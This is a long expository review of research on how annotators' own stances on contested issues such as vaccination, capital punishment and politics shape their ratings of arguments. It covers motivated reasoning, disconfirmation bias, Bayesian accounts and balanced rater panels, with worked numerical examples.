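# Do annotators' own views on a contested issue shape how they rate arguments about it? Evidence from balanced pro and anti panels

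## Rating arguments on issues where the raters take sides

Psychologists often ask people to rate how good an argument is in order to study reasoning, and computer scientists do so to train software to tell strong arguments from weak ones. On issues such as vaccination, abortion and gun control, raters usually already hold a view, and they tend to give higher ratings to arguments that agree with it. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency is a bias and how much they can still learn about the arguments from such ratings.

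A vaccine supporter and a vaccine sceptic might each rate how convincing they find this argument for vaccination, on a scale from 1 to 7: "Parents should vaccinate their young children against measles. Babies cannot complete the course of injections for some time, and until then they are safe only if most of the children around them are immune." The supporter might give it 6 and the sceptic 4.

Raters often find arguments for their own side more convincing. *I was right about vaccination* (Meppelink, Smit and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 480 Dutch parents of children aged up to four. Every parent read the same two texts of about 200 words, one for vaccination and one against, and rated how convincing each was from 1 to 7. The text for vaccination averaged 5.06 and the text against it 4.09. That difference grew by 0.48 for each extra point of confidence in vaccines on an 11-point scale, and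 parents with negative beliefs found the text against vaccination more convincing. Nearly nine in ten of the parents had followed the standard vaccination schedule, so the study included few firm opponents of vaccination. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

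### Quality, persuasiveness and attitude change

A stance is a person's position for or against a claim, here the claim that parents should vaccinate their young children against measles. It has a direction and a strength, so a parent with mild doubts and a parent who refuses every vaccine are both against the claim, but to different degrees. An argument is congruent for a rater when its conclusion matches the rater's stance, and incongruent when its conclusion opposes it. The same measles argument is therefore congruent for the supporter and incongruent for the sceptic.

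The two-point difference between their scores is a stance effect, meaning a difference in ratings of the same argument that is associated with the rater's stance. This association doesn't establish that stance causes the difference, because raters are not randomly assigned a stance, and supporters and sceptics may also differ in schooling or in how much they trust doctors.

Three further terms are easy to confuse. Argument quality is how well the reasons support the conclusion, whether or not anyone likes the conclusion. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar criterion, cogency, which requires that the premises deserve belief, bear on the conclusion, and together give it enough support. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing a rater says the argument is. Attitude change is how far an argument moves people's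 views, which researchers measure by comparison with a control group or with the same people's earlier answers.

In the measles case, the argument's quality, its perceived persuasiveness and its effect on the reader's view can diverge. Both raters read the same reasons, so on this definition the argument's quality was the same for both, but the supporter rated its persuasiveness 6 and the sceptic rated it 4. A story about a single child in intensive care might also convince both raters while giving little reason to vaccinate every child. Suppose both raters also stated, before and after reading, how strongly they agreed with the claim on an 11-point scale. The supporter started at 11 and stayed there, while the sceptic, who had given the argument the lower score, moved from 3 to 4.

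Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found a similar pattern when 124 students read arguments on contested issues. The students gave higher ratings to arguments that fitted their prior opinions. Yet after reading arguments from only one side, they shifted on average towards that side, whichever it was. Opinions also drifted towards the middle of the scale between the two measurements on issues where students had read nothing. Without a comparison with such issues, the sceptic's step from 3 to 4 could be drift.

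### Scoring one argument or choosing between two

Researchers collect judgments of arguments in two main ways. In a scoring task, the rater sees one argument and scores it, and the wording of the question determines what the score measures. The Dutch parents rated how convincing they found a text, which is perceived persuasiveness. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is quality. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked raters to answer yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stands in a speech on the topic, regardless of their own opinion. Clear instructions do not ensure that raters can follow them, and in the experiment by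 Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, participants' beliefs still affected their scores.

In a choice task, the rater sees two arguments and picks one. For *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness* (2025), for instance, annotators answered the question "Which argumentative text do you find more convincing?" Because the task has no scale, the answers of harsh and generous raters can be compared. But a single choice does not show whether the rater found one argument much better than the other, or found both poor.

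On divisive topics, comparing texts may also reduce the influence of raters' own views. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) studied judgments of whether a text is one-sided. Because readers with different backgrounds draw the line between biased and unbiased in different places, the researchers asked which of two texts was more biased, expecting the answer to depend much less on standpoint. For judgments of how convincing an argument is, that expectation holds only for some pairs of arguments.

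In an opposite-side pair, a rater chooses between two arguments for opposing conclusions, such as the measles argument and a text that urges parents to refuse the vaccine because of its side effects. A sceptic can pick the second text just because its conclusion seems right, without weighing the reasons in either, and a supporter can pick the first in the same way. The recorded choice doesn't show whether agreement decided it.

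In a same-side pair, both arguments have the same conclusion. If both favour vaccination, a vaccine sceptic rejects that conclusion in both cases and so has no reason on that basis to prefer either argument. Gretz and colleagues paired only arguments on the same topic and side for this reason, "to avoid annotator bias". However, same-side comparisons cannot show whether the best argument for vaccination is better than the best argument against it, no matter how many are collected.

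Raters' stance can still affect how they compare two arguments for the same side if supporters and sceptics prefer different kinds of argument. A supporter might be impressed by infection statistics, and a sceptic by the testimony of a parent who once shared the sceptic's doubts. *The partisan penalty*, a preprint on four studies with 4,406 participants, provides some evidence of such differences. Participants rated reasons for and against political positions, and partisans rated the other party's reasons lower than their own party's, even when both parties' reasons came from people who shared the rater's stance. However, these groups differed by party, and groups that differ only in stance on one issue may differ less in what they count as a good reason.

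### A model of a single rating

A simple equation keeps these influences apart:

rating = quality + leniency + b × congruence + interaction + noise

An argument's quality, expressed in points on the rating scale, is the part of a rating that is the same for every rater. Leniency varies by rater, with some people giving high marks to everything and others rarely going above the midpoint. Gretz and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question partly because annotators differ in this way.

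Congruence is +1 if the argument's conclusion matches the rater's stance and −1 if it opposes it. Agreement therefore adds b to a rating and disagreement subtracts b, so the gap between the camps is 2b. If the measles argument has a quality of 5, neither rater is generally lenient or harsh, and b is 1, the supporter gives it 6 and the sceptic gives it 4. The model assumes that agreement and disagreement have equally large effects. This is a natural assumption, since Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) described "mirror-image" errors of logic, in which each side is too lax with conclusions it likes and too strict with those it dislikes. The coding also ignores how strong a stance is. Bardolph and Coulson found that the bias in ratings grew steadily towards the extremes of opinion, so a graded measure of stance would often fit better than two values.

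With the interaction, the merit a rater sees in an argument can depend on congruence. Noise is everything else, such as a skipped line or a change of mood between arguments.

For a choice between two arguments, what counts is the difference between their ratings. Leniency drops out, because the same person judges both. In a same-side pair b drops out as well, since congruence is the same for the two arguments. In an opposite-side pair it counts twice: the congruent argument gains b and the other loses b, so the congruent one starts 2b ahead. If b is 1, a rater will prefer the argument for their own side unless the other is better by more than two points. (This leaves the interaction and the noise aside.)

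Meppelink and colleagues used the same subtraction to analyse their survey, taking each parent's score for the favourable text minus their score for the unfavourable one. This rules out leniency as an explanation of the result, but it cannot show whether supporters marked one text up or the other down.

If a researcher estimates the quality term by averaging ratings, it will include whatever both camps like, even a vivid anecdote that proves nothing. Experimenters avoid this by writing arguments that are better or worse by design. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues gave 112 Americans arguments on political topics. Some presented consistent evidence for their conclusion, while others included a passage of evidence against it. Their statistical model resembles the equation above, with a separate baseline for each participant instead of a leniency term. On a six-point scale, the consistent arguments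 scored 0.68 points higher, and each extra point of belief in the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, added 0.20. They found no evidence that the two effects interacted.

### A shift in level and a change of order

Suppose the supporter and the sceptic rate a second argument for vaccination, in which a mother describes having doubts, reading the safety studies herself and then vaccinating her son.

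| | Measles argument | Mother's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 6 | 5 |
| Sceptic | 4 | 3 |

The sceptic rates both arguments two points lower than the other rater does, but both raters think the first argument is better and would pick it if they had to choose. This is a shift in level, which b describes completely. A difference in leniency would produce the same shift, so a researcher would need to see how the sceptic rates arguments against vaccination to tell leniency apart from the effect of the sceptic's views.

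If the sceptic gives the mother's testimony 5 instead of 3, the sceptic ranks the testimony higher while the supporter ranks the measles argument higher. No value of b can produce this reversal, which requires an interaction. Both arguments now average 5, although neither rater thinks they are equally good.

However, an interaction does not always change the order of the arguments. In its simplest form, it is d × quality × congruence, where d is a fixed number. The difference between two same-side arguments is multiplied by 1 + d for a rater who agrees with their conclusion and by 1 − d for a rater who does not. If d is 0.5, a quality difference of two points becomes three points for the rater who agrees and one point for the rater who does not, so both still prefer the same argument. The order flips only if d is above 1 or below −1. A separate correction for each argument better describes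 reversals like the one in the example, because one argument appeals particularly to sceptics and another does not. A study can therefore find the same average gap between good and bad arguments in both camps, as Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues did, even if the camps rank some pairs of good arguments in opposite orders.

It is also hard to establish that raters' views merely stretch the gap between ratings without changing their order, because the result depends on how one reads the scale. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) found no interaction between belief and argument quality when the analysis treated ratings as evenly spaced. When the same ratings were reduced to two categories and analysed with signal detection, a method that measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, people with stronger beliefs separated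 good arguments from bad ones better. A reversal of order is stronger evidence, since stretching or squeezing a rating scale cannot turn a higher rating into a lower one.

### Four accounts of the gap

One view is that raters defend their own side. Because they want a conclusion to be true, they go easy on arguments for it and look for faults in the rest, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Another view is that raters are right to weigh their prior beliefs, because a person with grounds to doubt a conclusion also has grounds to doubt an argument for it. A third is that stance affects ratings but has much less influence on persuasion, so arguments shift supporters and opponents alike. The last is that argument quality itself differs from reader to reader, so there is no single correct score.

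The sceptic's 4 fits any of these explanations, so ratings of one argument cannot distinguish them. Much depends on whether raters' wishes or their beliefs cause the gap. A sceptic who would be relieved to learn that the vaccine is safe, but has read that it is not, may give the same score as one who hates to be wrong. It also matters whether stance changes how raters rank the arguments or only how high they score them, and whether the arguments they rate highly are the ones that change their minds.

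A balanced panel has equal numbers from each side of the issue, such as two vaccine supporters and two sceptics, so the +1s and −1s cancel in its average and b disappears. This corrects the ratings if both camps agree on the arguments' underlying quality and stance only raises or lowers their scores. If the camps rank the arguments differently, the average is a compromise between the two rankings and may match neither.

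## The view that raters defend their own side

If raters defend their own side, the vaccine sceptic gave the measles argument a 4 because the sceptic wanted it to be weak. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) explained how a wish could have this effect. She distinguished two goals people can have when they weigh evidence: an accuracy goal, which is to find the right answer, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer.

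In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias comes from how they search their memories for facts and rules of reasoning that support that conclusion. They do not notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". A sceptic who wants the measles argument to fail may remember a news story about a vaccine that regulators withdrew, but not think of all the vaccinated children the sceptic knows who are well. The sceptic then gives the argument a low score and thinks the score is fair because it rests on a real event.

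The need for a justification also limits the bias. Kunda described a 1989 experiment in which she and B. R. Sherman gave people a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine sped up the disease, which was unwelcome news for heavy caffeine consumers. Others read that caffeine slowed the disease, which was unwelcome news for light consumers. People who received unwelcome news rated the study's methods as less sound and listed fewer strengths, but they still rated the strong parts of the method above the weak parts.

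Some people may be less deceived about their own reasoning than Kunda supposed. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, concluded that people can see when moral concerns have swayed their beliefs, and that they find this acceptable. Raters like this would not need to believe they were being objective in order to favor their own side.

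### Supporters and opponents of capital punishment

The classic experiment on raters who take sides is about the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions take evidence for their view at face value and examine evidence against it critically. This leads to biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence for their own view as stronger than comparable evidence against it.

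Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe the original procedure. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, 24 in favour of capital punishment and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither group could prefer the study that supported its view merely because that study always had the better method.

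For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the finding, and reported how far it had changed their views. A second card described the method, criticisms of it and the replies to them. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, both on scales from −8 to 8. They also explained their ratings in writing and reported again how far their views had changed. The average ratings were as follows.

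| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each camp preferred the study that agreed with it, but the opponents were unenthusiastic even about the study on their own side, scoring it close to zero.

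This was an early balanced panel. Lord and colleagues recruited equal numbers of supporters and opponents to compare the two camps, but the same figures can also be used to score the two studies. Averaged over both camps, the study that found deterrence scores −0.35 for convincingness and the other scores −0.85, a difference of half a point on a scale that spans 16 points. A panel of supporters alone would have rated the first study 3.2 points higher than the second, and a panel of opponents alone would have rated it 2.2 points lower. If agreement had the same effect in both camps, the equation for a rating gives a quality difference of 0.5 and a b of 1.35, which means that agreeing with a study's finding raised its rating by 2.7 points relative to the other study.

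The word "polarization" in the title refers to the students' reports of how their views had changed. After the first card, both camps said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment after reading that it does not deter, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it after reading that it does. After the second card, which included criticisms, supporters reported a shift of 0.7 points towards capital punishment from the study that found no deterrence, and opponents reported a shift of 0.9 points against it from the study that found deterrence. Over both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

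Kunda thought this sequence fit her theory that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. But the experimenters supplied the criticisms, so the experiment does not show that people look for flaws unprompted. The reported shifts are also weaker evidence than the ratings, because the students estimated their own shifts. Guess and Coppock point out that the camps did not move apart in repeats of the experiment that compared answers from before and after. The ratings have held up better. For example, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation when people judged essays on two controversial issues.

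### How an opposing argument loses marks

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a sequence of steps between reading an argument and scoring it. Reading the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own beliefs about the issue. If the conclusion fits those beliefs, the reader stops there and scores the argument more or less as it stands. If the conclusion conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that undermines the argument's premises or conclusion. The reader then takes this material into account as well, which lowers the score.

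In the measles example, the supporter reads that babies depend on the immunity of the children around them, finds this sensible, and rates the argument. The sceptic keeps thinking, and within a few minutes might come up with a report of vaccinated children who caught measles anyway, and then a cousin's fever after an injection. The supporter may well have read the same report but had no reason to think of it. Even if both of the sceptic's objections are true and somewhat relevant, the comparison between the two sides is unfair, because the sceptic does not look as hard for objections to arguments against vaccination.

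Edwards and Smith saw that other explanations of the stance effect make different predictions. If opposing arguments set off an extra search, people should take longer over them and produce more thoughts about them, especially objections. If each camp simply remembers more facts that favour its own side, people should recall mostly those facts whichever argument they read, and about the same number each time.

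In the first experiment, 54 University of Michigan students rated the strength of one argument on each side of seven issues, such as abortion and whether parents may hit their children. The researchers had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each argument gave a single reason for its conclusion, for instance that the state should abolish the death penalty because it might kill innocent people. The researchers defined strength as the extent to which the conclusion follows from the reason, and reminded the students that this is different from agreeing with the conclusion.

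On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments on those five issues. When later given three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, they wrote more objections if they disagreed with it. The pattern also appeared, though less reliably, among students with moderate opinions. Yet across all the students, arguments for and against the seven positions averaged 3.53 and 3.57 on the seven-point scale. The researchers had picked issues that divided the students about equally, so the large differences between the two sides cancelled out in the averages.

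The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. The students said they knew relatively little about these issues, and Edwards and Smith suggested that the students were less motivated to attack the arguments. The students may also have had fewer counterarguments to draw on.

The students spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with, which counts against one part of Kunda's theory. As Edwards and Smith understood it, the theory predicts equal reading times, because people search memory for support for their own position whichever argument they read. The students listed their thoughts after giving their ratings, so those lists are less direct evidence. Someone who had just given an argument a low rating might have looked for reasons to justify it.

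The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found a similar pattern with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), they had students rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and accepted them with little criticism, but spent more time on opposing arguments and argued against them. When they could use labels identifying the speaker to choose what to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge proposed that people first have an automatic feeling for or against an argument, and that this feeling triggers these responses.

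The students who knew most about politics and those with the strongest views showed the most bias. A possible reason is that well-informed raters know more that they can use to refute arguments they oppose. If Taber and Lodge are right, replacing ordinary raters with knowledgeable ones could make the stance effect larger. However, in Bardolph and Coulson's study, students' scores on a political knowledge quiz did not help predict how they rated arguments. Students who cared more and had thought more about an issue showed somewhat more bias, as expected, but the effect fell short of the threshold Bardolph and Coulson had set.

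Asking people to be fair does not remove the bias, as the Michigan experiment showed. In experiments Kunda reviewed, people avoided some common errors if they were told before seeing the information that they would have to justify their judgments to others, but not if they were told afterwards. A more specific instruction may work better. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced biased assimilation to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This reduced the bias more than a request to be fair and unbiased did. This result would be expected if raters do not look for flaws in arguments they agree with, though they might fail to look out of carelessness as easily as out of a wish to be right.

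### Emotional and moral conviction

Better evidence of a motive would be a difference in ratings between people who are equally sure of their view but care about it to different degrees. If raters mark an argument down only because they find its conclusion improbable, how much they care about the issue should not affect their ratings.

Edwards and Smith tested this in a second experiment. They gave 212 students at Brown University a questionnaire on the death penalty that included a test of factual knowledge, and kept only those who scored near the average. Of these, 85 students with clear views for or against the death penalty rated the argument about executing innocent people. Among the students who disagreed with it, those with strong feelings rated it as weaker and wrote more objections to it than those who held equally extreme opinions with less emotion.

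Many of those objections were the same point in different words. In the first experiment, one participant answered the claim that gay and lesbian couples should not adopt by writing that such couples can provide as much care as heterosexual ones, then that they can provide as much supervision, and as much money. The instructions had asked for distinct thoughts. In the second experiment, students with strong feelings repeated themselves in this way much more often when they disagreed with the argument, which looks more like trying to win than trying to estimate the argument's strength. The ratings support this reading less than the lists of thoughts do. The test of whether emotion widened the gap between the camps fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the researchers measured the students' feelings instead of assigning them.

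More recent work examines moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (*Political Psychology*, 2026) reports a two-wave survey experiment in which American adults evaluated scientific findings and expert recommendations that agreed or disagreed with their policy views. The stance effect appeared again, and it was largest for views held with strong moral conviction.

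The details fit the disconfirmation model less neatly. As people's moral conviction increased, they gave higher ratings to science and experts on their own side. Among the Brown students, strong feeling had been associated mainly with harsher treatment of the other side. The 2026 finding suggests that moral conviction makes people less critical of what they agree with. Advice to read opposing arguments more patiently would not correct this.

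This bias showed little sign of spreading to people's attitudes towards science in general. People who give harsh ratings may still be open to evidence. *The Role of Moral Conviction in Shaping Public Attitudes About Science*, a dissertation on climate change, genetically modified food and gene editing, concluded that people with strong moral conviction were more critical of scientific evidence against their position but could still be persuaded by it.

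### The left and the right

In the United States, researchers have argued for years about whether conservatives are more biased toward their own side than liberals. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in which people evaluated otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their political side. The average correlation between whether the information supported their side and how favorably they evaluated it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is no real difference.

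Individual studies also support this view. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* concluded that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny scientific claims that conflict with their attitudes. The topic also matters. In a study co-authored by Erik Nisbet of Ohio State University and reported by the news site PsyPost, conservatives lost some trust in science over climate change and evolution, and liberals over fracking and nuclear power. The researchers warned against concluding that both sides are equally wrong on every issue.

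In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected to the meta-analysis. They argued that many of the experiments could not show bias in either camp, because people can reasonably rate information differently depending on what they already believe. They also pointed to other research in which conservatives scored lower on measures of open-minded and reflective thinking. The first objection is more serious here because it applies to nearly every experiment on the stance effect. The second concerns styles of thinking, and people with different styles might still favour their own side equally when they rate an argument.

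The dispute matters to anyone who averages ratings over two camps, because opposite biases cancel only if they are equally large. In the Stanford ratings, supporters of capital punishment put the study that supported their view 3.2 points ahead for convincingness, and opponents put theirs 2.2 points ahead. Both camps may have been equally biased and the study finding deterrence half a point better, or the two studies may have been equally good and the supporters more biased. The second explanation is quite plausible because the researchers had swapped the methods between the two findings, but with only 24 students in each camp the difference could also be chance. The results of a meta-analysis of American liberals and conservatives also may not carry over to vaccine supporters and sceptics, who do not divide neatly by political party.

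### Telling a wish from a belief

The supporters of capital punishment in the Stanford experiment presumably wanted it to deter murder, but they also believed that it did. A study that found otherwise was both unwelcome and surprising to them, and either could explain why they rated it lower. Kunda conceded this about the experiment. Many researchers go further and argue that it can be rational to trust a surprising study less. Edwards and Smith's model does not settle the question, because it assumes that people start searching for objections when an argument conflicts with their beliefs. Edwards and Smith said that the model had no motivational component, and they left open whether a motive triggers the search.

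To separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe, researchers can compare people who have similar beliefs but different stakes in the answer. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference, although they had presumably heard much the same things about caffeine as the women. Prior beliefs alone don't easily explain these results. However, people chose how much caffeine to consume, and the women who consumed a lot may have had their own reasons to think it harmless.

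Experimenters can also change the motive directly. *When Beliefs Yield* tested whether affirming another source of self-worth makes people less defensive about an issue. Participants who had done so were more persuaded by evidence against their views on capital punishment than those who had not. Self-affirmation provides no information about whether executions deter murder, so it should not affect a rater who is only comparing the evidence with prior beliefs. The experiments concerned persuasion more than the scoring of arguments, but they provide some of the clearest evidence that people are motivated to defend their own views.

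*Of preferences and priors* came closer to the rating task, with four studies and 4,010 participants. Some people judged the quality of a politically relevant scientific study before they knew its results, which provided a benchmark for the ratings of others who had already learned whether the results suited their side. The analysis also separated what people wanted to be true from what they already believed, and each was associated with its own bias. This is strong evidence that wishes play some part. However, wishes and beliefs usually go together, so if the questions about beliefs miss part of what a person believes, that part can show up in the analysis as an effect of the person's wishes.

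*The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, a doctoral thesis, however, judged the evidence that people's desires bias their beliefs to be "relatively undiagnostic", and argued that a charge of bias requires a clear standard of unbiased judgment. The blinded ratings provide such a standard, but only when the experimenter can hide the conclusion of the evidence, and an argument about vaccination usually reveals its conclusion in the first sentence. Researchers who collect ratings of such arguments tend to record each rater's side, which reflects both what the rater believes and what they would like to be true. A difference between the two sides' ratings is therefore compatible with motivated reasoning but does not establish it.

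## The view that prior beliefs belong in a sound judgment

The vaccine sceptic who gave the measles argument a 4 may have thought its conclusion unlikely. Suppose the sceptic had read and believed several reports of vaccine injuries. An argument that conflicts with those reports is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees with them, and a careful reader would allow for that, whatever they hoped to find. Supporters and sceptics could then rate the argument differently even if they all only wanted to get the answer right.

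Probability theory gives this view its most exact form. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, building on a 2007 model by Hahn and Oaksford, treated an argument as a claim together with some evidence for it, and a person's belief in the claim as a probability. Bayes' rule, a theorem about probabilities, then determines how far the evidence should change the belief:

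odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.9 means odds of 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 3 triples the odds, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

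The ratio helps explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, one person argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and another argues that a drug is safe because a medical journal reported 50 studies that found no side effects. Both argue from a lack of contrary evidence. Nobody would have disproved ghosts whether or not they existed, so the ratio for that argument is close to 1. The ratio for the drug argument is higher, because 50 studies would probably have found side effects if the drug had any.

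### Scoring the argument or the conclusion

Suppose the measles argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 for both raters. Before reading it, the supporter gave the claim a probability of 0.9 and the sceptic gave it 0.1.

| | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.90 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Sceptic | 0.10 | 3 | 0.25 |

The raters will agree if they score how much the argument should move a reader, as measured by the ratio. But if they score how believable the conclusion is after reading the argument, the supporter will give a much higher score, and neither rater will be wrong. A question such as "How convincing is this argument?" can mean either, so some of the stance effect may come from raters who reason well but answer the second question.

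A third possibility is that raters score how far their own belief moved. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, defined a strong argument as one that should change beliefs a lot. The definition applies only when the arguments being compared start from the same prior belief, because people with different priors can move by different amounts, as the supporter (6 percentage points) and the sceptic (15) did in the table. Raters who scored arguments by how far they had moved would therefore often give higher marks to arguments against their own side, but experiments find the opposite.

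The raters may also disagree about the ratio itself. Hahn and colleagues regard the probabilities as each person's own degrees of belief, so the strength of an argument depends partly on its audience. This makes the Bayesian account flexible, perhaps too flexible. Bayes' rule can show whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other but, as Hahn acknowledged, not whether the starting beliefs are true. A sceptic with badly mistaken beliefs about vaccines can follow the rule perfectly. Researchers who don't measure raters' starting beliefs can also make the account fit almost any set of ratings after the fact.

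Hahn nevertheless wanted a standard for argument quality that does not depend on what people find convincing. Persuasion researchers often choose strong and weak arguments by asking a test group to rate them. In Hahn's view, these ratings show only that the group found some arguments strong, not that the group was right.

### How a surprising claim lowers trust in its source

Readers can also reasonably use their prior beliefs to adjust how much they trust whoever makes an argument. Hahn and colleagues used a model in which a source's report depends on whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable.

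For example, a health website states that a vaccine is safe. The supporter and the sceptic have never seen the site before, and both put the probability that it is reliable at 0.5. A reliable site always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says "safe" half the time, whatever the facts. The supporter puts the probability that the vaccine is safe at 0.9, and the sceptic puts it at 0.1.

Imagine 100 such websites, of which 50 are reliable. The supporter expects 45 of the reliable sites and 25 of the unreliable ones to say "safe". Since 45 of those 70 sites are reliable, the supporter should now put the probability that the website is reliable at 45/70, or about 0.64. The sceptic expects only 5 of the reliable sites and the same 25 unreliable ones to say "safe", so the sceptic should put that probability at 5/30, or about 0.17.

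This calculation involves no wishful thinking. The two readers started with the same trust in the website and read the same words, but one now thinks the website is probably reliable and the other thinks it probably isn't. They still agree about how much the statement should count, because for both of them a website of this kind says "safe" with probability 0.75 if the vaccine is safe and 0.25 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.

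They will disagree about the next statement, though. If the same website makes a claim on an unrelated topic, the supporter should give it a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and the sceptic 1.4. A disagreement about one fact can therefore lead to disagreement about everything a source publishes.

In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source combined multiplicatively, as the Bayesian approach predicts, so the effect of better evidence depended on who presented it. Raters often see no source, but they still have to take some premises on trust. Few people could check for themselves when babies complete a course of injections, for example. The website example applies to premises of that kind, but much less to the step from the premises to the conclusion, which readers can judge for themselves.

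### Why the same gap fits both accounts

Someone who defends motivated reasoning as the explanation can reply that if the sceptic reached the 0.1 through years of wishful reading, a correct calculation still passes on that bias. People who want something to be true also tend to believe it, so a gap between two camps could come from the desire or the belief. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, asked 466 people how far they supported capital punishment and how well they thought it deterred violent crime. The two answers correlated at 0.72. Among another 463 people, support for trigger warnings and belief that they reduce anxiety correlated at 0.62.

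Random assignment doesn't solve this problem by itself. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examined two common designs. In one, people read about studies with the same methods but opposite findings, as in the Stanford experiment on capital punishment. In the other, they read the same information with endorsements from different parties. Both designs are meant to change only how welcome the information is, but they can also change how plausible it seems. An unwelcome finding is usually surprising too, and voters who think their party is generally right can treat its endorsement as evidence. Tappin and colleagues therefore argued that a difference in ratings does not show that motivation caused it.

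*The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* reached a similar conclusion about why Americans disagree about climate change. The evidence was equally consistent with people rejecting unwelcome information and with people trying to be accurate but differing about which evidence is credible. It therefore doesn't establish the second explanation or rule out motivated reasoning.

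### News that is unwelcome but not surprising

Researchers can separate wishes from beliefs by giving people information that they would like or dislike but consider no more likely to be true than false. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) did this with questions about numerical facts, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants first gave the median of their beliefs, a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Accurate guesses improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

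Each participant then received a message saying that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. The participant did not know the source and had to judge how likely it was to be True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million people and reads that the answer is greater than 60. By the participant's own account, the answer has a 0.5 probability of being greater. True News and Fake News would therefore each have sent this message with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the participant has no reason to trust the message more or less than before. But a Republican might like to believe that crime rose under Obama, and a Democrat that it fell.

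Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analysed the answers of 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among people with stronger party preferences. Participants rated messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, 3.7 points less likely to be true than political messages that suited their party and 4.8 points more likely than those that did not. A repeat of the experiment a year later with new participants confirmed the main results.

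Half the participants made a second guess after reading the message. They were more likely to follow messages that suited their party, but this difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. Participants who were just cheering for their party could have done so in their first guess and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction. On political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Fake News always pointed away from the right answer, so people who followed it made their original error larger.

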